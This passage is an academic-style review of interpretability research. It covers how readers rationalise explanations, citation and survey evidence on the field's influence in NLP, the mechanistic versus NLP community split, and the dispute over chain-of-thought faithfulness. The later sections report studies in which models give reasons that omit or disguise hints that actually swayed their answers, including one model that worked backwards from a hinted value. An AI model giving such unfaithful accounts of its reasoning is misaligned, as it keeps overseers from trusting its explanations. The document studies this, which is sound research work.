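People gain little from explanations they like, and Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2022), in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, attribute this to how easily people understand language. Someone who sees the word "dull" highlighted in a film review knows at once why it matters to the review. The model may use the word differently, but the reader relies on their own knowledge of language and believes they have understood the model. Sevastjanova and El-Assady call this rationalisation.

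They say that avoiding it requires an explanation to be faithful and complete, and to take account of the reader's mental model, meaning the ideas about language that the reader already has. In their account, a faithful explanation leads to understanding if it matches the reader's mental model or if the reader changes that model to fit. A reader who refuses to change it will rationalise the explanation instead. An unfaithful explanation does harm if the reader adjusts their ideas to it, and less harm if it makes them sceptical.

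This scheme leaves out unfaithful explanations that confirm what the reader already believes. These may be the most dangerous, because they give the reader no reason to be sceptical or to change their ideas. The demand for completeness is also doubtful. Sevastjanova and El-Assady themselves cite research showing that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and a full account of a large model would be unreadable. They also start from the disputed view that language models learn only the form of language, not its meaning. Their argument doesn't need that premise, since a reader can rationalise whenever the model's process differs from their own.

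*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, by Jacovi and Goldberg, examines systems that select words and then classify them. It separates causal attribution, which identifies what led to a decision, from social attribution, in which people interpret the explanation as they would interpret human behaviour. When a person underlines "disappointed" in a review, others assume they underlined it because it supports their verdict. Readers assume the same of a machine's highlights, even if it selected the word for some other reason. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for "aligned faithfulness". An explanation must be faithful and also match the "social attribution of the intent" behind the model's chain of decisions, according to the definition as quoted in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022).

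Sevastjanova and El-Assady want explanations that gradually correct the reader's ideas, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg want to change the system so that its highlights affect the decision in the way readers already assume they do. Changing the system seems more practical for a customer who sees one explanation and has no time to learn, but a developer who uses a model every day can reasonably be expected to adapt.

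Some evidence fits the worry about rationalisation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) put errors into chains of reasoning and asked people to judge them. People who noticed an error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. The strongest influence on trust was whether participants agreed with the model's verdict. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, 83% of responses rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. The figure was only 56.5% for the CoT that DeepSeek R1 had produced before answering.

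### Explanations in conversation

Singh and colleagues are more optimistic about explanations in natural language. Their position paper, in the version titled *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, argues that narrow forms such as heatmaps limited older methods. A language model can describe more complex patterns, in general terms for one reader and word by word for another. People can also ask it follow-up questions, such as why it didn't choose a different answer. The paper cites interviews in which physicians and policymakers strongly preferred explanations given as dialogue.

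If readers rationalise because explanations leave gaps for them to fill, a conversation could help by letting them ask instead of guess. It could also adapt explanations to different stakeholders without a separate method for each, which would address Calderon and Reichart's complaint. But the follow-up answers come from the same kind of process as the original explanation, and Singh and colleagues name "hallucinated" explanations, which are wrong or have no basis, as the main challenge. Fluent answers to every question may make a reader more certain of a false explanation.

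People may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared highlighted words with explanations written by a language model, in a tool for spotting fake reviews. Participants strongly favoured the written explanations, and their ratings of how well these supported decisions averaged 1.13 standard deviations above neutral. But Hase and Bansal had found that opinions of explanations did not predict their usefulness. Singh and colleagues say that studies of people's judgements are often uninformative, and that the ideal test is whether an explanation improves a real outcome. They cite a 2023 meta-analysis in which explanations of language models ranged from useless to very useful. The interviews with physicians show a demand for conversational explanations but do not yet show that these improve outcomes. The experiment by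 Marusich and colleagues doesn't refute the idea that conversation helps, since its participants read a single explanation and could not reply.

### True explanations that fail and untrue ones that help

Arora and colleagues provide the clearest example of a faithful explanation with limited benefit to its users. The explanations were the word weights of a simple linear classifier, so they were completely accurate. Participants who could see the weights reversed the classifier's label on 36.7% of the reviews, compared with 8.2% for those who could not. After the weights were removed, the two groups reversed it on 16% and 15%, respectively. The weights were useful as a reference, but participants had learned little from them that they could apply to new reviews.

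An explanation can also be true without answering the user's question. Hase and Bansal describe a film review that the model rated as positive. The explanation was a rule that reviews like this one are very likely to be positive if they contain "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the model's rating after "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary". Even if the rule was accurate, it did not cover reviews without "bittersweet". The model rated the new version as negative, and only 7 of 13 responses predicted this.

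The classifier that imitated BERT helped people change BERT's output, even though its weights did not describe BERT's process. It gave each word a fixed weight, whereas BERT processes words in context. But it matched BERT's output on 88% of the reviews used to build it, and its strongest words suggested useful edits. People could also try each edit on BERT and drop the ones that failed. A developer looking for a model's weaknesses can test edits in this way, but a loan applicant cannot.

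Two-sided arguments might be useful because they give readers grounds for judging the answer itself, as the documents did in the fact-checking experiment. DeepSeek V3 wrote them without access to how DeepSeek R1 had computed its answers, so they could be faithful to that computation only by accident. They may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right, but a developer couldn't rely on them to learn why the model gave it.

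## The influence of interpretability research on the rest of NLP

Explanations are also meant to help the researchers who build language models, but critics complain that they rarely do. These critics say interpretability papers describe models without showing how to improve them, so they have little effect on the rest of NLP. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) tested this complaint by counting citations, surveying 138 people and labelling the themes of 556 papers by hand.

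They defined "interpretability and analysis" broadly, to cover any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work internally. This includes probing a network's activations, as well as testing a system's robustness or measuring its social biases.

### Counting citations

Mosbach and colleagues started from 9,248 papers published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. They added the papers that cited these or were cited by them, which produced a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. Since 2020 both conferences have had a submission track for interpretability and analysis. This track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that existed throughout those years.

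Papers from other venues have no such track, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict one from the title and abstract. Its F1 score was 0.61, which they attribute largely to many papers fitting several tracks. When they compared its predictions with their own labels for the 556 papers, all of its interpretability labels were correct, but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers.

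Mosbach and colleagues call this error conservative because it undercounts interpretability papers, but it inflates one of their main results, that most citations to interpretability papers come from other tracks. When the classifier misses an interpretability paper, that paper's citations to other interpretability papers count as coming from outside. They repeated the count using only conference papers, whose real tracks they knew. Of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers, 846 (37%) came from the same track and the rest from outside it, which supports their claim without relying on the classifier. But in the larger graph, other tracks received similar shares of their citations from outside, so interpretability is neither unusually isolated nor unusually influential by this measure.

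Citation rates for interpretability work also varied across areas of NLP. Among the conference papers, such work made up 11.2% of the references in the large language models track and 1.3% in the sentiment analysis track.

Average citation counts can mislead, because a few papers receive most of a field's citations. Suppose that three papers in one track have 2, 3 and 100 citations, and three in another have 5, 6 and 7. The first track has the higher average, 35 against 6, but two of its three papers have fewer citations than any in the second. The Citation Success Index avoids this problem by measuring the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another group published in the same year. In the example, the first track's paper has more citations in 3 of the 9 possible pairings, so its index is 33%.

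The index comparing interpretability papers from 2023 with machine translation papers from the same year was 57.1%, a modest lead for interpretability, since 50% would mean the two were even. Only two tracks, ethics and large language models, came out ahead of interpretability that year.

The other measure, betweenness centrality, is based on the shortest chain of citations connecting each pair of papers. A paper's score is roughly the share of these chains that pass through it, so papers that link otherwise separate topics score high. The median interpretability paper scored higher than the median paper of every other track except large language models.

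Mosbach and colleagues take this to mean that interpretability work plays a central role in NLP. But researchers can cite a paper without using its findings. For example, a study of BERT's neurons might link a paper on translation to one on summarisation only because both use BERT and mention the study in passing.

### What researchers said

The survey ran from March to June 2024 and had 138 respondents, 61% of whom worked outside interpretability and analysis. Of all the respondents, 133 called work in the field important. Among those outside the field, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed their view of what models can and cannot do. Only nine respondents said it did not affect their work.

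The figure of 133 is weaker evidence of influence on the rest of NLP than it looks. The question was whether the work was important "and if so, why", with a list of reasons to tick and a single box for people who thought it unimportant. Two thirds ticked "explainability for users", for example, which has no bearing on whether the rest of NLP has changed.

On two other questions, which were closer to the complaint, most respondents thought that the previous five years of progress in NLP would have been slower without findings from this research, but not impossible. 72% considered the research very important for work on bias and 63% for work on reasoning, but 31% considered it unimportant for the engineering of large language models, and the complaint is mostly about engineering.

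People who worked on interpretability gave it less credit for progress than outsiders did, as did people who read a lot of it or often used its concepts. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the field better. Or outsiders may read only its best-known papers, while insiders judge it by the average paper. If so, the outsiders' ratings mainly reflect the effect of a few famous papers.

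### Citing a finding and building on it

Mosbach and colleagues also examined the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability. Most of these introduced widely used models, methods or datasets, such as the language model BART. The 50 papers often cite interpretability research. To judge whether these citations matter, the researchers used their data source, Semantic Scholar, which automatically marks some citations as "highly influential". Of the 50 papers, 22 had at least one such citation to interpretability work.

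They conclude that highly influential work acknowledges interpretability findings but is "likely not driven by them". For example, developers introducing a new model might mention, as background, that earlier studies found grammatical information in BERT's activations, but train the model as they would have without those findings. The reasons for citing also support this conclusion, since researchers cite the best-known interpretability papers mostly as background but cite the best-known papers from other tracks mostly for their methods.

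The counts of 22 and 28 are weak support by themselves. Twenty-two of 50 is a large minority, and Mosbach and colleagues give no comparable figure for another track, such as machine translation, so it is hard to say whether 22 is high or low.

Interpretability had a clearer influence on less famous papers. The researchers looked at 456 papers from outside the field with a "highly influential" citation to one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and over a third of them proposed new methods. Many new techniques for in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, cite an analysis of those examples. Many methods for reducing bias cite two datasets that measure stereotypes in language models.

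Mosbach and colleagues present these papers as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability never leads to better models. This is right under their broad definition of interpretability, but a dataset that measures how often a model prefers a stereotype doesn't explain why it does so. A critic who had probes, heatmaps or circuits in mind could accept the example and still maintain that those methods never lead to better models.

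Some respondents shared the critics' concerns. A quarter of the answers to the survey's question about what was missing from the field mentioned a unified picture. The next most common concerns were practical usefulness, improvements to models, and actionability, which *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) later proposed as a criterion for judging the research. Other respondents, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," rejected measuring interpretability by its effect on NLP.

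The argument continued after the survey, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes reactions to the field as ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

### What the study could miss

People who like interpretability research are more likely to spend 12 minutes on a survey about it. Mosbach and colleagues advertised theirs on public mailing lists to reach others, but also within their own networks. PhD students made up 41% of the respondents, and there were only five full professors and one practitioner from outside research. The 61% counted as working on other subjects were those who had not ticked "Science of LMs", a broad research area that included interpretability along with subjects such as learning theory. Respondents' enthusiasm is least likely to explain the finding that insiders gave the field less credit than outsiders did, because enthusiasm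 for their own subject should have raised their ratings.

Citation totals also include citations made in criticism or out of convention, and they can miss practical influence, such as when a developer fixes a model after reading about a probe but publishes nothing. The study leaves out effects on regulation, users' trust and other sciences. One respondent pointed out that the survey asked whether interpretability was useful, but not whether it was the best use of limited time and money.

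The most serious gap is in the choice of venues. The graph starts from ACL and EMNLP, but researchers have published much of the work on mechanistic interpretability at machine-learning conferences or on blogs. Counts of that literature depend heavily on where one looks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the academic database Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications from 2024. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for research on the subject, draws on about 13,000 papers and blog posts selected by topic, including some from blogs that do not appear in conventional databases.

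The survey partly makes up for this, since respondents could name any paper. Of the 29 papers that more than one respondent named as an influence, about 17% dealt with mechanistic interpretability. Some of the field's vocabulary has also spread. The term "residual stream", which refers to the running vector that each layer of a transformer adds to, became popular through a report that Anthropic's researchers published on their own website.

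### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) explain in *Mechanistic?* why one field published in such different places. Both are NLP researchers, and Wiegreffe had co-written "Attention is not not Explanation". In their account, two groups were studying the inner workings of language models but hardly read each other's work for several years.

One group of interpretability researchers formed within NLP. By 2016 they were examining what recurrent networks had learned about grammar, and they later studied attention maps, single neurons and probes. They held their first workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and ACL gave interpretability its own track in 2020.

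The other group began in computer vision, where explaining a model usually meant making a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most. Evidence against these heatmaps was accumulating, and Chris Olah recalls that when he was at Google Brain, a senior colleague said "all interpretability is bullshit" because of them. In 2020, at OpenAI, Olah began to describe work on circuits in image models as "mechanistic", hoping the name would persuade such people to take a second look. Several of the researchers later moved to Anthropic, where they turned to language models in 2021.

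Many later interpretability researchers came from outside NLP, or even from outside machine learning. Arguments that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival had drawn them to the subject, and they hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. As a result, many NLP researchers did not know this community existed, and its members may have mistaken the NLP researchers' silence for lack of interest.

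### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

As the groups met, the word "mechanistic" became harder to define. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses. In the strictest sense, research is mechanistic if it identifies causes at the level of a model's intermediate activations. In a looser technical sense, any study of a model's internals counts. The word can also describe work by members of the community that formed around Olah's research, whatever its method. Finally, some people use it for all interpretability research.

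These definitions conflict on ordinary cases, such as Vig and colleagues' 2020 study of gender bias in language models, which used activation patching. The table applies the four definitions to that study and to three kinds of work from earlier sections.

| Work | Finds causes inside the model | Studies the model's internals | Comes from the mechanistic community | Is interpretability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
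| Anthropic's circuit for the capital of Texas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vig and colleagues on gender bias | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hewitt and Liang's probes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deleting words from a film review | No | No | No | Yes |

Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, suspected in 2024 that the difference was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". This suspicion had some basis. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, avoided a strict definition in an influential guide and said that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and taste in research. He credited activation patching to a paper that had used it to edit facts in a model, and he counted the technique as mechanistic but not the paper.

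### Rediscovery or a new question

That paper appeared in 2022, two years after Vig and colleagues used the technique. NLP researchers made many similar complaints once mechanistic work began to appear at academic conferences in 2023. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticised one paper for ignoring about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. Andreas joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Popular introductions to the mechanistic literature often started with work from 2021 or 2022, so newcomers were unlikely to find the older research.

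Overlooking earlier work can deny researchers credit and also lead others to relearn the same lessons. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 why a probe needs a baseline, and the field repeated part of that lesson when it later found that SAE features from random networks can get good scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces SAEs to research on sparse coding from the 1990s, and likens today's search for circuits to work from the same decade that extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks.

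Some people in AI safety made the same criticism. *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accused the community of reinventing and renaming existing research. One of its examples was program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, which it described as necessary for mechanistic interpretability. A commenter thought the charge was far too strong, pointing out that people in many sciences had studied toy problems and arrived at theories that later helped with real ones.

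Defenders of the newer work reply that it addresses a different question. According to Nanda (2024) in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the field's core hypothesis is that models learn algorithms that people can understand, and its task is to reverse-engineer those algorithms. Probes, by contrast, don't reveal the steps of an algorithm.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the most developed version of this reply. They require a mechanistic explanation to meet four conditions:

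- It explains the network itself, not the software around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- It traces causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
- An experiment could show it to be false.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and "explanatorily" faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the one is only behaviourally faithful, because it gives the model's answer but not its steps.

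Ayonrinde and Jaburi set similarly demanding conditions for saying that a model represents something. Suppose a probe can read sentiment from a model's activations for film reviews. This meets only their first condition. They would also want to see that removing this information makes the model classify reviews less well, and that copying it from a negative review into a positive one makes the model classify the positive review as negative.

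This sets mechanistic work apart from the heatmaps that Olah wanted to leave behind, but much less convincingly from NLP research. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite NLP studies from 2018 and 2021 that tested probes by intervening on the model, and many early studies of single neurons did the same. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the mechanistic work on language a direct continuation of earlier NLP research.

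Much mechanistic work also fails to meet the stricter definition, which allows no gaps in an explanation. Induction heads, one of the field's best-known discoveries, are an example. When a model reads "ABABA", one attention head helps another to find an earlier "A" and attend to the token after it, so the model predicts "B". Earlier studies had mostly described heads one at a time, and NLP researchers were excited to learn how two of them work together. But the account doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern, or how it turns the attention to "B" into a prediction.

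The complaint about rediscovery is justified for particular methods, such as probing and activation patching, but the study of how components interact added something new. Neither point depends on a researcher's community, so there is good reason to judge each study by the evidence for its claims and ignore the community label.

### A shared name

Many NLP researchers have since adopted the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to incentives, because the newer community brought students, attention and millions of dollars in grants from charities concerned with AI risk. They worry that a common name hides the remaining division, so that people keep duplicating each other's work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka are more positive, and think the clash led both sides to re-examine and combine their methods. Probing, for instance, now often counts as mechanistic.

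The groups appear to have moved closer. The 2025 paper on open problems by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organisation Apollo Research, as well as academics such as Mor Geva, who had worked with Mosbach on the study of influence. Geva and Saphra also both co-wrote *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) shows rapid growth at the academic conferences it tracks, with 100 papers on the topic in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before.

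In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that people concerned with AI risk might lose faith in mechanistic interpretability and withdraw some of its funding. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a split within the field. One camp still hopes for a full explanatory theory of neural networks, while the other, which includes Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, mainly wants interventions that work in particular cases.

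## The dispute over chain-of-thought as explanation

Most people who want to know why a language model gave an answer read the text it wrote, not its activations. Chain-of-thought (CoT) is an especially tempting explanation because it comes before the answer and so looks like a record of how the model reached it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., July 2025) argues that CoT is too unreliable to serve as an explanation without further checks. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) replies that the most common test makes CoT look less faithful than it is. The titles echo the 2019 exchange over attention weights, and the disagreement is again partly about what counts as an explanation.

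### What a faithful chain requires

Barez and colleagues set out their criteria with a small geometry problem. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm, by Pythagoras' theorem, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. For this text to be a faithful explanation, it must have all of these properties:

- Soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as the rules of logic.
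- Causal relevance: the steps affect the answer. If one can replace a step with its opposite and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- Completeness: the text includes every relevant cause of the answer.

Now suppose the prompt also contains the false sum "5 + 12 + 13 = 32". The model might copy 32 into its last step and give it as the answer, without mentioning where the number came from. A reader would think the model had made an arithmetic mistake. The CoT would be incomplete because it leaves out the real cause of the error.

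Soundness is an odd requirement for faithfulness. If a model adds three numbers wrongly and writes down the wrong sum, its CoT accurately records a bad calculation. In a November 2026 revision, Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly necessary, since a model can reason badly, but they still list it among the properties they call jointly necessary. They also add causal dependence as a separate criterion, which requires the answer to come from the written reasoning.

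The dispute is mainly about how complete a chain of thought must be. Barez and colleagues expect it to include the causes that decided the answer, but not every internal calculation, and they accept that an incomplete one can be informative.

### How many papers rely on it

To find out how often researchers treat CoT as an explanation, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent arXiv papers that mentioned CoT in their abstracts and had at least eight pages, dating from April 2024 to June 2025. They used GPT-4o to review the most relevant passages of each paper. By GPT-4o's count, 244 papers built a model or dataset around CoT and presented CoT as making it interpretable. These included 16 of the 42 papers on medicine and 17 of the 27 on autonomous vehicles.

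The instructions to GPT-4o were leading, because they stated that CoT is not interpretable before asking whether the paper claimed otherwise. A paper could also be counted as claiming that CoT is interpretable if it used "interpretable" loosely, to mean that people can read the output. The researchers sorted 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 83 of them.

The November version uses a better test, identifying which of a paper's claims would become false if CoT did not reflect the model's computation. For example, a method that diagnoses a model's mistakes by reading its CoT would fail, while a paper that merely praises CoT as transparent would be wrong only in that description. GPT-4o classified 217 of the 1,000 papers as having a method or a safety argument that depended on faithful CoT, including 14 of the 35 papers in medicine.

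This figure is probably too high as well. In a random sample of 100 papers, GPT-4o labeled 10 as dependent that a human annotator did not. Most of them used CoT in their methods, for example as a training signal, without claiming that it explained anything. GPT-4o would label about 22 papers as dependent in a typical sample of 100, so the annotator rejected nearly half. GPT-4o may also have missed some dependent papers, which would offset some of the error. But even half of 217 is more than a hundred papers, so the assumption is common.

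### How chains go wrong

Barez and colleagues ran no experiments on language models themselves. They collected results from earlier studies and sorted them by how the CoT fails.

In the best-known kind of failure, something in the prompt sways the model's answer, but the model gives other reasons for it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), they biased the prompts by suggesting an incorrect answer or reordering multiple-choice options. The reordering always put the correct option in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, biased prompts cut accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers and did not mention the reordering.

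In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how they inserted six types of hint into questions from two multiple-choice knowledge tests. The models usually chose the hinted answer, often when they would have chosen differently without the hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

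Anthropic researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that gave the value of a cosine as 0.8 and ended at 4. An analysis of its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

Another failure is silent correction. A model might write that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16 cm, then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and get the right perimeter. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have found the 13 in some way that it didn't write down.

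A model may also take a shortcut that its chain of thought leaves out. On hard competition mathematics problems, models sometimes made nonsensical leaps and still reached the correct solution. Barez and colleagues also cite Claude's claim that it carried the one when it added 36 and 59. This example doesn't quite fit, because Claude gave that explanation after its answer, when asked. It is evidence about explanations that models write afterwards, and chain of thought might be more or less accurate than those.

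The July version adds some results with meaningless text. On certain tasks, models did better when they could produce a row of dots before answering, and models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Part of the improvement from CoT may therefore come from the extra computation that more tokens allow, regardless of the words.

These failures do different amounts of harm. In the November version, Barez and colleagues call a rationalised hint "actively misleading" because the CoT describes a decision process that did not operate. A silent correction leaves an inconsistency that a careful reader can notice from the text alone. Barez and colleagues say a hidden shortcut makes the CoT "lossy, not false". Zaman and Srivastava want to draw a similar distinction, but they apply it to hints as well.

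Barez and colleagues suspect that the architecture of transformers is partly to blame. A transformer does many things in parallel, but text presents steps one at a time. To find the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, carry out a calculation and match the question to similar ones from its training. In a test they cite, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the CoT did not change the answer, which they take to mean that the step had little effect. But if a model has several ways to reach an answer, removing one may not change the answer even if the model was using it, as in Méloux and colleagues' network with two interchangeable nodes. Deletion tests can therefore make a step look less relevant than it was.

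The paper ends with three recommendations:

- Researchers should not treat CoT as sufficient for interpretability without further verification, though they can go on using it to communicate.
- They should adopt rigorous tests of faithfulness where decisions depend on it.
- They should develop causal methods of validation, such as activation patching, or a second model trained to recognise reasoning that played no part in the answer.

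In November they replaced the last of these with a more immediate demand that anyone who claims CoT makes a system interpretable should also report faithfulness test results. They still want the causal methods, but say the detailed ones are resource-intensive and scale poorly.

### Silence about a hint

The figures of 25% and 39% come from the hint test, which Zaman and Srivastava call the Biasing Features test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option from the one it chose. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, because the hint evidently influenced those answers. They count the new CoT as faithful if it acknowledges the hint and as unfaithful otherwise.

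Zaman and Srivastava object that this test treats an omission as a falsehood. Any short text about a computation spread over billions of parameters has to leave things out, and the hint may be one of them. The CoT might still describe part of the process accurately.

They ran the hint test on three small models, using questions about science and general knowledge. One kind of hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an option. Another gave the answer in metadata, and the third marked an option with black squares, after examples in which the squares had marked the right answer. In every combination, about 80% or more of the CoTs failed, which agrees with the earlier studies. They then ran two other tests on the CoTs that had failed.

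Lanham and colleagues introduced the Filler Tokens test in 2023. It replaces the whole chain of thought (CoT) with three dots and asks the model to answer from there. If the answer changes, the CoT affected the original answer and passes the test.

The other test, from Tutek and colleagues (2025), changes the model's parameters. They train the model to make one step of the CoT, such as "metals conduct electricity", improbable, while limiting other changes to the model. They then ask the question again without any CoT. If unlearning a single step changes the answer, the whole CoT passes. The test applies only where the model originally gave the same answer with and without CoT.

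These are the results for two of the models on ARC-Easy, a set of 2,376 school science questions:

| Model and hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Failed the hint test | Of those, passed Filler Tokens | Of those testable, passed unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, professor | 1,427 | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-4B, metadata | 2,282 | over 99% | 19% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-4B, black squares | 69 | 100% | 49% | 55% |
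| Llama-3.2-3B, professor | 161 | 98% | 39% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, metadata | 160 | 100% | 48% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, black squares | 95 | 100% | 61% | 97% |

Many of the CoTs that failed the hint test therefore contributed to the model's answer. But the results depend heavily on the setting. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, Gemma's CoTs failed both tests in all 83 cases with the professor hint. When Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, switched its answer because of metadata, only 1 of the 659 CoTs that left out the hint passed the Filler Tokens test.

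The unlearning test is also rather easy to pass, because a CoT passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. When Zaman and Srivastava chose the test's settings for Gemma, they required that at least 95% of answers to unrelated questions stay the same. If each round of unlearning accidentally changed an answer 5% of the time, a five-step CoT would have a 23% chance of passing by accident.

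A larger difficulty is that both tests measure whether the CoT influences the answer, not whether it tells the reader how the model reached it. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a question concerns an electrical path. After a hint, the model reinterpreted this as a physical path that had to stay unobstructed, which suited the hinted option. Such reasoning can influence the answer and so pass both tests, but a reader who saw the strained interpretation would not learn that the hint had prompted it.

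Barez and colleagues would call such a CoT unfaithful because it is causally relevant but incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete but possibly faithful. The two groups could agree on every fact about the case and still disagree on the label. The stricter label seems right here, because the missing hint is the most important fact for a reader who wants to know why the model chose that option. It seems less apt when a model omits one of several routes that all led to the same answer.

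### Asking the same question many times

Zaman and Srivastava also tried to distinguish incomplete from unfaithful reasoning experimentally. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so its CoT varies between attempts. If it omits the hint only because a short account has to be selective, some of its attempts should mention the hint. They argue that further attempts should not help if the text has no connection with the real process.

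For each question they drew 128 samples. Let $n$ be the number of samples in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and $c$ the number of those that acknowledged the hint. Then

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ samples chosen at random from the $n$ all fail to acknowledge the hint. One minus the fraction is the probability that at least one of them acknowledges it, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this over the questions. Suppose the model switched its answer in all 128 samples for a question and acknowledged the hint in 13. A single sample has about a 10% chance of acknowledging the hint, but the chance that at least one of 16 samples does is about 84%. The table compares this with a question on which only one sample in 128 acknowledges the hint.

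| Samples that acknowledge the hint | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 128 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 1 of 128 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

With the professor hint, Gemma's average came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. The averages hardly moved with the metadata and black-squares hints. The main exception was Qwen-3-32B, a larger model trained to reason at length, whose scores rose with all three hints.

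One objection is that faithful@$k$ rises with $k$ whenever a model acknowledges the hint in some samples and not in others, so a model that was only occasionally faithful, by luck, would also produce a rising curve. Zaman and Srivastava concede that the measure cannot rule this out in a single case. They argue that luck would produce similar growth for every type of hint, apart from different starting rates, whereas they found a steep rise for one type and almost none for the others.

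But different starting rates alone can produce that pattern, as the table shows. In the original hint test on ARC-Easy, which used one CoT per question, Gemma acknowledged the professor hint in 17% of its switches and the metadata hint in 0.4%. If those were the chances for every sample, faithful@16 would be 0.95 for the professor hint and 0.07 for the metadata hint, so the first curve would be steep and the second nearly flat.

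The rise does establish a more modest point, that on many questions Gemma acknowledges the hint in some samples but not in others. If it always acknowledged the hint on 10% of questions and never on the rest, faithful@$k$ would stay at 0.10 however many samples one drew. On the questions where acknowledgment varies, the model can report the hint even though some CoTs omit it. But a user normally sees only one CoT and can't tell whether it is one that acknowledges the hint.

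Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that tight length limits explain much of models' failure to mention hints, but drawing more samples doesn't test this, because each sample is still under the same limit. Chua and Evans offer better evidence. They found that DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length, mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, though the two models were also trained differently. The 59% is well above the 39% that Chen and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1, so the rate on one set of hints does little to predict the rate on another.

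There is also a problem with how Zaman and Srivastava detected acknowledgements. They used a language model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge whether each CoT acknowledged the hint, and checked 100 of its verdicts by hand. Their figures imply that 16 of the 100 CoTs acknowledged the hint. The judge found 5 of these and wrongly credited 9 others. Wrongly crediting about 10% of CoTs could push faithful@16 to 0.84 even if no sample acknowledged the hint. The flat curves for metadata and black squares show that the judge did not make mistakes at that rate for every hint, but it might have done so for the professor hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated Filler Tokens and the unlearning test on CoTs that contained no words from the hint and found much the same results, but they did not recheck faithful@$k$ in this way.

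### Whether the hint works through the chain

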